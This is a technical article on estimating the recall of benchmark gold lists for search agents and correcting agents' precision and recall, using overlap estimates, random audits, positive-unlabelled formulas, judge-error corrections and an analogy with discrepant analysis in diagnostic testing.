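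The gold list can take the place of one agent. With two lists, the limit on N is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. For 80 listed answers and 60 finds, with 54 in common, this correctly implies that gold-list recall is *at most* 0.90. With 60 in common, the limit on recall is 1.0, which is true but useless. Only the row with 40 in common gives a false limit, 0.67, because that agent searched where the annotators hadn't and the assumption of positive dependence fails. Chang and Zhang give the same warning about specialists that cover different parts of a collection, and advise using the limit within one specialism.

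Overlap between the agents' finds can't provide a lower limit on recall, because the overlap would be the same no matter how many items all the agents were unable to find.

### A fourth reviewer or an audit

Suppose the venue can pay for 200 more expert reviews. It could add a fourth AI reviewer and have the experts judge its new nominations. Each of the three existing reviewers found 30 acceptable papers that the other two missed. If the fourth is of the same kind, one should expect it to find at most 30 acceptable papers that all three missed. In general, the expected number of new relevant items is at most the number found by exactly one agent, divided by the number of existing agents. This limit doesn't apply to a new kind of agent.

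The alternative is to have experts judge a random sample of the 800 papers outside the pool. A sample of 192 estimates the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence. If at least 150 are missing, the sample should also turn up 36 or more of them. This audit is better at finding papers and needs no assumption about the reviewers, but it uses nearly the whole budget. It also leaves a lot of uncertainty, since an estimate of 150 missed papers would mean the true number is between 100 and 200, and recall between 38% and 55%.

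Based on these results, Chang and Zhang advise operators to rate agents on the assessor's verdicts instead of on agreement, and to report recall as an interval because "a single number claims too much". They also recommend comparing the value of another agent with that of an audit before paying for either, and basing the size of the audit on the desired accuracy. The number of agents doesn't affect the size needed.

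They also advise having agents nominate separately, judging every nominated item and recording which agents found it. If the venue had sent the experts only papers with two or more nominations, the experts would have seen 30 of the 120 acceptable papers. Nobody would have judged the other 90, which had one nomination each and are the basis for the estimate of missed papers.

The results ignore chance, which is their main weakness for gold lists because the lists are often short. Two independent searches will sometimes overlap less than expected by luck, making the supposed lower limit on missed answers too high. In the example, a pair overlap of 4 instead of 6 would raise the limit from 150 to 225, and an overlap of 8 would lower it to about 113. Benchmark makers would do better to add up the counts over many similar questions than to trust the limit for any single one.

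### Auditing a random sample of the excluded items

If one of the two lists is a random sample, the lists are independent by design. Doerfler and colleagues call the random sample an anchor stream and use it to estimate how many breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had a recurrence. Their first list contains validated reports of recurrences and need not be representative. For the second, staff checked the medical records of 200 patients, chosen at random regardless of whether a report existed for them.

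For a gold list, the equivalent is to sample from the candidates that aren't on it. If 2% of the sample turns out to be valid, about 2% of all the excluded candidates are missing answers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that sampling the excluded items is necessary unless one makes further assumptions. Verdicts on the included items can't rule out that every excluded item is relevant, because those verdicts would be the same if that were true.

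A small audit can easily give a misleading estimate of recall. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search returns 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it doesn't return. Its true recall is 0.25. But if assessors check a sample of 100 returned and 100 unreturned documents, the average estimate is 0.31. About one time in 20, the unreturned sample contains no relevant documents, and estimated recall is 1. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own system a reason to keep the sample small.

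A confidence interval for recall helps if it is calculated with a suitable method. The usual normal approximation gave one team in a TREC legal search task an interval of 0.49 to 1.07, although recall cannot exceed 1. In simulations based on that task, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average.

Webber recommends a method that starts from a weak prior belief about the number of relevant documents in each part and updates it with the sample. The method then draws 40,000 plausible pairs of counts, calculates recall for each, and takes the middle 95% of those recall values as the interval. For the same team, this gives 0.45 to 0.93. In each of Webber's three simulated settings, the intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average.

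Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate a guaranteed lower limit instead. Their example has 100,000 sentences, of which a filter selects 30,000 and excludes 70,000:

1. Annotators check 300 excluded sentences, chosen at random, and find none relevant. At most 853 of the 70,000 are then relevant.
2. They check 500 selected sentences and find 100 relevant. At least 4,983 of the 30,000 are then relevant.
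3. Recall is at least 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or 85.3%, with 95% confidence in both limits together.

If the first sample had contained two relevant sentences, the upper limit on missed ones would have been 1,668, and the guaranteed recall would have fallen to about 75%.

For a gold list, the second step is unnecessary when every listed answer has been verified. The list must stay fixed during the audit. If its makers add the answers that the audit finds, they need a fresh sample to certify the longer list. When valid answers are rare, annotators who wrongly accept even a small share of candidates can greatly inflate the estimated number of missing answers.

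### The open web can't be sampled

A random audit needs a collection in which every item has a known chance of selection, but the open web has no complete register of pages to sample from. Search engines return pages that match a query, so sampling their results is another search that can miss relevant pages. These include pages that no other page links to and pages that exist only after a visitor fills in a form.

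Sampling web pages would be too inefficient anyway, because valid answers are so rare. Suppose a list has 80 answers and its makers want to show that fewer than 20 are missing. If each missing answer is one item in the collection, they would have to check about 14% of the items outside the list and find no valid answers, however large the collection is. In the 553 million documents that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used, that would be 77 million. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no other valid audit can do fundamentally better without extra assumptions. To succeed 95% of the time when nothing is missing, such an audit would still have to check at least 4.5% of the items outside the list on average.

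An audit is practical when the set of candidates is modest. Suppose a question asks which companies in a registry of 2,000 sell a certain product, and the gold list has 80. If annotators check 300 of the other 1,920 at random and none qualifies, they can be 95% confident that the list is missing at most 17 companies and that its recall is therefore at least 80/97, or 0.82. This estimate doesn't cover companies that never registered.

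QUEST-LOFT, with 328 entities and 100 questions, would also suit this method. If a random check of 1,000 unlisted question-entity pairs found no valid answer, the lists would be missing at most about one answer per question on average.

### Estimators from knowledge bases

Makers of knowledge bases have the same problem, and Razniewski and colleagues review several ways to estimate the number of missing entries.

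One method treats each edit to Wikidata, a collaborative knowledge base, as a random draw from the real world. If the database has D members of a class, and recent edits touched n of them, including f1 that were touched only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the total is D/(1 − f1/n). With 80 members, of which 50 were edited and 10 of those only once, the estimate is 100. When nearly every edit touches a new member, there are probably many more to find.

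In tests on Wikidata, estimators of this kind converged on the true number for five of eight classes. Razniewski and colleagues caution that such experiments are hard to judge because few classes have a known total.

The same formula could use answers from several search agents instead of edits. But if all the agents miss the same pages, they will soon stop finding new answers, and the estimate will settle on the number that such agents can find. A very thorough contributor who adds many entries at once causes the opposite problem, because many of those entries will have been found by no one else, which pushes the estimate up. One solution for paid crowd workers caps each person's new entries at two standard deviations above the average.

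Another approach uses Benford's law, which describes many kinds of numerical data, such as city populations. About 30% of the numbers begin with a 1, 18% with a 2, and the share keeps falling with each digit up to 9. Suppose that 40 of the 100 cities on a list have populations that begin with a 1. If the complete list follows the law, at least 33 cities are missing, because it would take that many more to bring the share down to 30%. Few benchmark questions have answers with suitable numbers, and a list that matches the pattern perfectly could still lack half of its entries.

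### Official totals

If a reliable source already gives the total number of answers, N, there is no need to estimate it. Razniewski and colleagues use the example of a database that lists two awards for Marie Curie. If she received 37, the database's recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%. Totals like this appear in ordinary text, for example in a sentence that gives the number of Nobel laureates in physics.

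The total must cover the same things as the question. Two sources can give different totals for a country's islands because one includes rocks, or for its cathedrals because one includes destroyed ones. The date matters too, and the makers must leave wrong entries out of the count. Many benchmark questions add conditions that no agency counts. A published total for all trials of mRNA vaccines, for example, gives only an upper limit on the number that began in 2024.

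A benchmark maker could run the overlap estimate on questions with a known total, measure its error, and use that to correct the estimates for questions without one. If the estimated gold-list recall averages 0.90 when the true figure is 0.80, the estimates for similar questions are probably too high as well. The correction wouldn't transfer perfectly, since sets that someone has counted are probably easier to search.

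### The methods ranked by their assumptions

Webber describes the general trade-off. Random sampling needs few assumptions but gives wide intervals, while stronger assumptions narrow the interval and move the uncertainty to the assumptions themselves. He calls the independence of two searches "unrealistic". From the weakest assumptions to the strongest, the methods are:

| Method | What must be true | What it gives |
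|---|---|---|
| Official total | The source is right and counts what the question asks for | Gold-list recall itself |
| Random audit | The collection contains every possible answer, and the verdicts are right | A lower and an upper limit |
| Overlap as a limit | Answers that one search found are no harder for the others | An upper limit only |
| Two-list estimate | The two searches are independent | A single estimate |
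| Good-Turing estimate | Each find is like a random draw from the true set | A single estimate |
| Benford's law | The complete list follows the law | An upper limit only |

A fixed multiplier, like the one in AstaBench, belongs below all of these unless someone has tested it on questions with known totals.

Most open-web questions have no official total and no collection to sample, so the best available method is to use the overlap between agents' finds to set an upper limit on the share of true answers in the gold list. This works best with agents that use different search engines, languages and sources, because agents that search alike leave the limit close to 100%. Benchmark makers have to verify every agent's extra finds, but they need to do this anyway to get precision right. They can then state that the gold list contains at most, say, 85% of the true answers, but they can't set a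 minimum.

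## Positive-unlabelled evaluation: correcting the scores and reporting gold-list recall

A benchmark maker can correct the agents' scores using an estimate of gold-list recall. The formulas come from research on positive-unlabelled data, in which some positive examples are labelled and all other examples, positive or negative, are unlabelled.

Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give medical records as an example of positive-unlabelled data. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes. Similarly, an answer that isn't on a gold list may still be right. They define label frequency as the share of positives that are labelled. For a gold list without wrong entries, this is gold-list recall, g.

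### Why precision needs g and recall doesn't

Most methods for positive-unlabelled data assume that the labelled examples are a random sample of the positives. For a gold list, this means assuming that the missing answers were omitted at random. Measured recall, the share of listed answers that the agent found, is then an estimate of its recall over all true answers.

Precision starts from the agent's answers instead. Each correct one has a probability g of being on the list, so c correct answers produce about g × c hits. Dividing by g reverses this:

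true precision = measured precision / g

true recall = measured recall

F1 is then calculated from the corrected precision and the measured recall. In the worked example, the agent with 48 hits had a measured precision of 0.64 and a measured recall of 0.60, with g = 0.8. The correction recovers its true scores: a precision of 0.64/0.8 = 0.80, an unchanged recall of 0.60, and an F1 of 0.686.

The result depends heavily on g. With an estimate of 0.9 instead of 0.8, precision comes to 0.711 and F1 to 0.651.

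Jain and colleagues write the precision formula differently, using the share of positives among the unlabelled examples. They multiply this share by recall, then divide by the share of unlabelled examples that the classifier accepts. On the open web, nobody knows either share, but both have the number of unlabelled items as their denominator, so it cancels out. In the worked example, 20 true answers are missing from the list, recall is 0.60 and the agent has 27 extra finds. The precision of the extra finds alone is therefore 20 × 0.60/27 = 0.44, so 12 of them are valid. Adding the 48 hits gives 60 correct answers out of 75, or 0.80 again.

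### Tests with hidden labels

Jain and colleagues tested their correction on 12 public datasets with complete labels. They measured each classifier's true performance, then kept the labels of up to 1,000 positives and treated the remaining examples as unlabelled. They tried to recover the true score from this partly labelled data, and repeated the test 50 times per dataset. The score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all cutoffs.

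| Dataset | True score | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected with the real share of positives | Error, corrected with an estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.004 | 0.056 |
| Landsat | 0.882 | 0.265 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| Concrete | 0.914 | 0.752 | 0.163 | 0.321 |
| Bank | 0.478 | 0.158 | 0.029 | 0.382 |
| Average of all 12 | | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

If the true share of positives among the unlabelled examples is known, the correction removes about nine tenths of the error on average. With an estimated share, it still reduces the error on 11 of the 12 datasets, but more than doubles it on Bank, where only 9.5% of the unlabelled examples were positive and the estimate was off by 0.24. Jain and colleagues conclude that the corrected measures were "uniformly more accurate", but their own figures for Bank contradict this.

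They also chose the labelled positives at random in every test. The results therefore support the correction when its main assumption holds, but don't show what happens when annotators and agents miss the same answers.

### When the omissions aren't random

The worked example shows what happens then. The agent's true scores are the same in every row (precision 0.80, recall 0.60, F1 0.686), and g is 0.8:

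| Hits | Measured precision | Corrected precision | Recall | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.686 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| 40 | 0.533 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.571 |

With 60 hits, measured precision was already right, but the correction raises it to a perfect score. The divisor should have been the listed share q, which is 1 for this agent. With 40 hits, the correction raises precision too little.

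Bekker and Davis describe weaker assumptions, under which the chance of a label depends on the example. For instance, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends partly on how severe the symptoms are. Under one of these assumptions, positives that look more like negatives are less likely to be labelled. This seems realistic for gold lists, because a borderline answer takes more work to confirm. If agents also tend to leave such answers out, q is larger than g and the corrected precision is too high.

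Using a separate g for each kind of answer can solve this. In the earlier literature-search example, g was 0.8 for well-known papers, 0.2 for obscure ones and 0.44 overall, and the agent's measured precision was 0.45. Dividing 0.45 by 0.44 gives a precision of 1.02, which is impossible. Dividing the hits in each group by that group's g gives 24/0.8 + 3/0.2 = 45 correct papers among the 60 returned, or a precision of 0.75. The count and the precision both match the true values in the example, as does the resulting recall of 45/100.

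Jain and colleagues also got some corrected values above 1 for another metric. They capped these at 1, but note that such values suggest the assumptions may not hold. A benchmark maker who gets a precision above 1 should look for the cause before capping it.

### Correcting precision by judging the extra finds

Checking the extra finds, as in the worked example, gives precision without g. If v is the share of the extras that are valid:

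true precision = measured precision + (1 − measured precision) × v

For the agent with 48 hits, 12 of the 27 extras are valid, so precision is 0.64 + 0.36 × 12/27 = 0.80. The formula works equally well for the agents with 60 and 40 hits because it does not depend on why answers are missing from the list.

Checking a random sample of the extras is often enough. Suppose an agent has the same proportions over a whole benchmark, with 4,800 hits and 2,700 extras. Experts check 100 of the extras and accept 44, so the estimated valid share is 0.44 ± 0.10 (95% confidence). Extras make up only 36% of the agent's answers, so the margin for precision is much smaller, and the estimate is 0.80 ± 0.035. This is the precision of all the answers pooled together. If the benchmark averages precision over questions, verdicts on extras from short answer lists need more weight, because one valid extra among ten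 answers changes a question's precision more than one among 100.

For this agent, it would be better to count the judged extras when calculating precision but use the original gold list for recall. Adding the 12 valid extras to the gold list and rescoring the agent raises its measured recall to 60/92, or 0.652, although its true recall is still 0.60. This is because the expanded list includes all 12 answers the agent contributed but still lacks eight valid answers it didn't find. Its F1 becomes 0.719 instead of 0.686.

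If an independent estimate of g is available, such as one from an official total or a random audit, recall can be corrected even when the omissions aren't random. The verdicts on the extras reveal q, and the formula from the worked example then works in reverse:

true recall = measured recall × g/q

For the agent with 60 hits, q is 1 and g is 0.8, so the correction lowers a measured recall of 0.75 to the true value, 0.60. Comparing q with g also tests the random-omission assumption for each agent. However, g can't be estimated from the agent's own overlap with the list, because that always gives q.

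| What the benchmark maker knows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| g, and that omissions are random | Measured precision / g | Measured recall |
| Verdicts on the extras only | Measured precision + (1 − measured precision) × v | No correction possible |
| Verdicts and an independent g | Measured precision + (1 − measured precision) × v | Measured recall × g/q |

### When the judge makes mistakes

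Language models can check far more extras than experts can, but their errors change the estimated valid share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of valid answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of invalid answers it rejects):

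true valid share = (accepted share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Of the 12 valid and 15 invalid extras, it accepts 10.8 + 4.5 = 15.3 on average, or 57%, which would give the agent a precision of 0.844. The formula corrects the valid share to 44% and precision to 0.80.

A judge accepts too many extras when few of them are valid. If only 5% are valid and the judge classifies 95% of both valid and invalid extras correctly, it accepts 9.5%, almost twice the true share. This is likely for benchmarks with nearly complete lists, where a careless check could make the lists look much less complete than they are.

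To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, experts have to label some examples themselves. Suppose that they label 100 valid and 100 invalid ones for the benchmark with 2,700 extras. Using Lee and colleagues' variance formula, and ignoring the sampling error in the judge's own verdicts, the margin for precision is as follows:

| How precision is estimated | Margin (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
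| Judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 | ±0.034 |
| Judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 | ±0.012 |
| Experts judge 200 extras directly, with no model | ±0.025 |

So the weaker judge isn't worth using here, since the same 200 expert verdicts give a better estimate without it.

One set of labelled examples can serve several agents only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on each agent's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that sharing a set requires justification, and recommends publishing the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the worse one ahead.

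### Discrepant analysis: re-judging only the disagreements

Checking only the extras resembles discrepant analysis, a disputed practice in medicine. Researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one, and use a third test only on the people for whom the two disagree. They then correct the older test's results and recalculate the new test's accuracy. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explain the motive in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates Computed by Discrepant Analysis*. If the new test is more sensitive, many infected specimens may be positive on it but negative on the old one. Similarly, an agent that searches better than the annotators may find many correct items that are missing from the gold list.

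The US Food and Drug Administration advises against the practice in FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Its example has 220 people:

| New test | Older test | People | Of these, actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

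The two tests agree on 211 of 220 people (95.9%). A perfect third test on the other nine shows that the new test was right about eight. Correcting the older test's results for those eight raises agreement to 219 of 220 (99.5%), and the new test now seems to detect 45 of 46 ill people (97.8%). In fact, 51 people are ill and it detected 44 (86.3%). The difference comes mostly from six ill people whom both tests missed and nobody retested.

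Sensitivity is the medical name for recall, and those six people correspond to true answers that are missing from both the gold list and the agent's output. Omitting them is the same error that raised recall to 0.652 when the agent's own extra answers were added to the list.

FDA notes that even using a coin flip as the third test would raise agreement, because results can move from disagreement to agreement but not the other way. Similarly, a team that re-judges only its own agent's extra finds can raise its score but not lower it. If a reviewer flipped a coin for each of the 27 extras, the agent's precision would rise from 0.64 to about 0.82. Adding the accepted extras to the list would raise recall and F1 too.

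*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) reports that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is, and that its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how many specimens are abnormal. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that researchers typically don't recommend discrepant analysis. It is still used, however. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results and reported that positive agreement improved to 95.3%, although 34 discrepancies remained unresolved. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handles this better because it describes the results of retesting discordant specimens but leaves the main figures unchanged.

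For unbiased estimates, the FDA says researchers must also check some of the cases where the two tests agree. This is easy for an agent's precision, because its answers consist only of hits and extras, so researchers can check the extras and a random sample of the hits. If three of the 48 hits were wrong entries on the list, precision would be 57/75 = 0.76 instead of 0.80. For recall, the cases of agreement include everything that is neither on the list nor in the agent's answer, and the open web doesn't allow a random audit of those.

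### Why one average g can't correct a benchmark's mean score

Benchmarks usually report precision averaged over questions, and it would be convenient to divide that average by the average g. But this gives the wrong result even when g is known exactly for each question and omissions are random:

| | Measured precision | g | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Question 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
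| Average | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Dividing the averages gives 0.475/0.75 = 0.633, while the true average is 0.70. This shortcut weights each question by its g, so the second question counts half as much as the first. If the agent had instead done better on the question with the complete list (0.90 and 0.50), the shortcut would have given 0.767, which is too high. The shortcut is right only if the agent's precision is unrelated to the completeness of the lists, which is doubtful because questions that are hard for annotators are often hard for agents.

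The benchmark maker has to correct each question's scores, compute its F1, and then average the F1 scores. Calculating F1 from average precision and average recall can give a different result. Suppose an agent has precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.90 on one question, and precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.50 on another. Its F1 is 0.643 on both questions, so its average F1 is also 0.643. Its average precision and average recall are both 0.70, which would give an F1 of 0.70.

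Correcting each question separately can overstate precision, because estimates of g for single questions are rough. If the estimate for the second question were equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, its corrected precision would be 1.125 or 0.75, which average 0.94, above the true 0.90. A reasonable compromise is to group questions with similarly complete lists and use one g for each group. Judging the extras avoids the problem, at least for precision.

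### The case for reporting gold-list recall

Benchmark makers should publish an estimate of gold-list recall for each type of question, with its interval, method and date, beside the raw and corrected scores. Readers need this estimate to tell whether an F1 of 0.89 leaves room for improvement or is the best that a perfect agent could get. They can use it to calculate that maximum and the range of possible true recall.

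The estimate has to be separate for each question type because an overall figure hides differences between types. A benchmark with an average g of 0.8 might combine complete lists of election winners with lists of companies that are missing half their answers. It is also sensible to group questions by their number of conditions, because gaps add up when a question combines conditions, as in QUEST.

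Readers need to know how and when a gold list's recall was estimated, because some methods give only an upper limit and the true set may grow. A gold list with 80 of 100 true answers has a recall of 0.80, but if ten new answers appear within a year, its recall falls to 0.73.

The raw scores should stay because corrections can make things worse, as they did for Bank. Jain and colleagues likewise recommend reporting corrected measures alongside the usual ones. But the raw scores could have clearer names. When the comparison test is imperfect, the FDA asks researchers to report "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity, and to give fractions such as 490/500 beside the percentages. A leaderboard could similarly use the label "recall of listed answers". The FDA also advises against discarding equivocal results, and suggests calculating the scores twice, once counting those results as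 positive and once as negative. Doing this for debatable answers would show readers how much the scores depend on the interpretation of the question, which deleting those answers conceals.

Checking the extra finds should add little to the annotation time. WideSearch's annotators needed 2.33 hours per task, so 200 tasks would take about 466 hours. If checking one extra find takes ten minutes, checking 100 takes about 17 hours, less than 4% of that time. Estimating g takes longer, especially with a random audit, though the overlap method mostly reuses the verdicts on the extras.

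An estimate such as 0.80 may look more exact than it is, but reporting an interval or a one-sided limit mostly solves this. Even if the makers can say only that g is at most 0.85, readers learn that a perfect agent's F1 on a question with such a list would be at most 0.92. If the makers report no estimate, readers are left to treat the lists as complete, which means assuming that g is exactly 1.

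The dependence on untestable assumptions is a more serious problem, because answers that every search missed make the estimate too high. Publishing the estimate without its assumptions could even do harm, because readers might trust the list more than before. It is therefore better to state the assumptions and to prefer one-sided limits. The estimate is still worth reporting, since the raw scores rely on the stronger assumption that nothing is missing.

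Correcting precision matters even to users who only want to know which agent is better. Dividing every agent's precision by the same g preserves their order by precision, but it can change their order by F1. In the worked example, a cautious agent led a thorough one by 0.593 to 0.574 on F1 against a list with a recall of 0.8. Correcting precision raises their F1 scores to 0.645 and 0.651, which restores the true order. If the agents have different listed shares, their order by precision or recall can be wrong as well. Yang and colleagues also found reversals between real models in their experiments. A ranking also doesn't show how many relevant trials an agent misses, which someone who relies on it to find them all needs to know.

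### A sample report

This report describes a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions and one agent. The first table would be the same for every agent:

| Question type | Questions | Listed answers | Gold-list recall | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official total exists | 60 | 1,176 | 0.98 | Published totals | March 2026 |
| Registry | 70 | 900 | 0.90 (0.85–0.95) | Random audit of unlisted entries | April 2026 |
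| Open web | 70 | 800 | At most 0.80 | Overlap between the list and two other agents, assuming that answers found by one search are no harder for the others | April 2026 |

The second table gives the counts from which anyone can recalculate the agent's scores:

| Question type | Answers returned | Hits | Extra finds | Valid extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official total exists | 1,100 | 980 | 120 | 20 |
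| Registry | 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 60 |
| Open web | 900 | 560 | 340 | 40 |

The scores use the combined counts for all questions of a type, which avoids the averaging problem but gives long lists more weight:

| Question type | | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official total exists | Measured | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| | Corrected | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Registry | Measured | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
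| | Corrected | 0.78 | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) |
| Open web | Measured | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| | Corrected | 0.67 | At most 0.60 | At most 0.63 |

Two experts checked all 740 extra finds without knowing which agent had returned them. They counted 12 debatable answers, all to open-web questions, as wrong. Counting them as correct would raise the corrected precision for those questions to 0.68. The experts also checked 200 randomly chosen hits and rejected one, but the scores don't correct for this.
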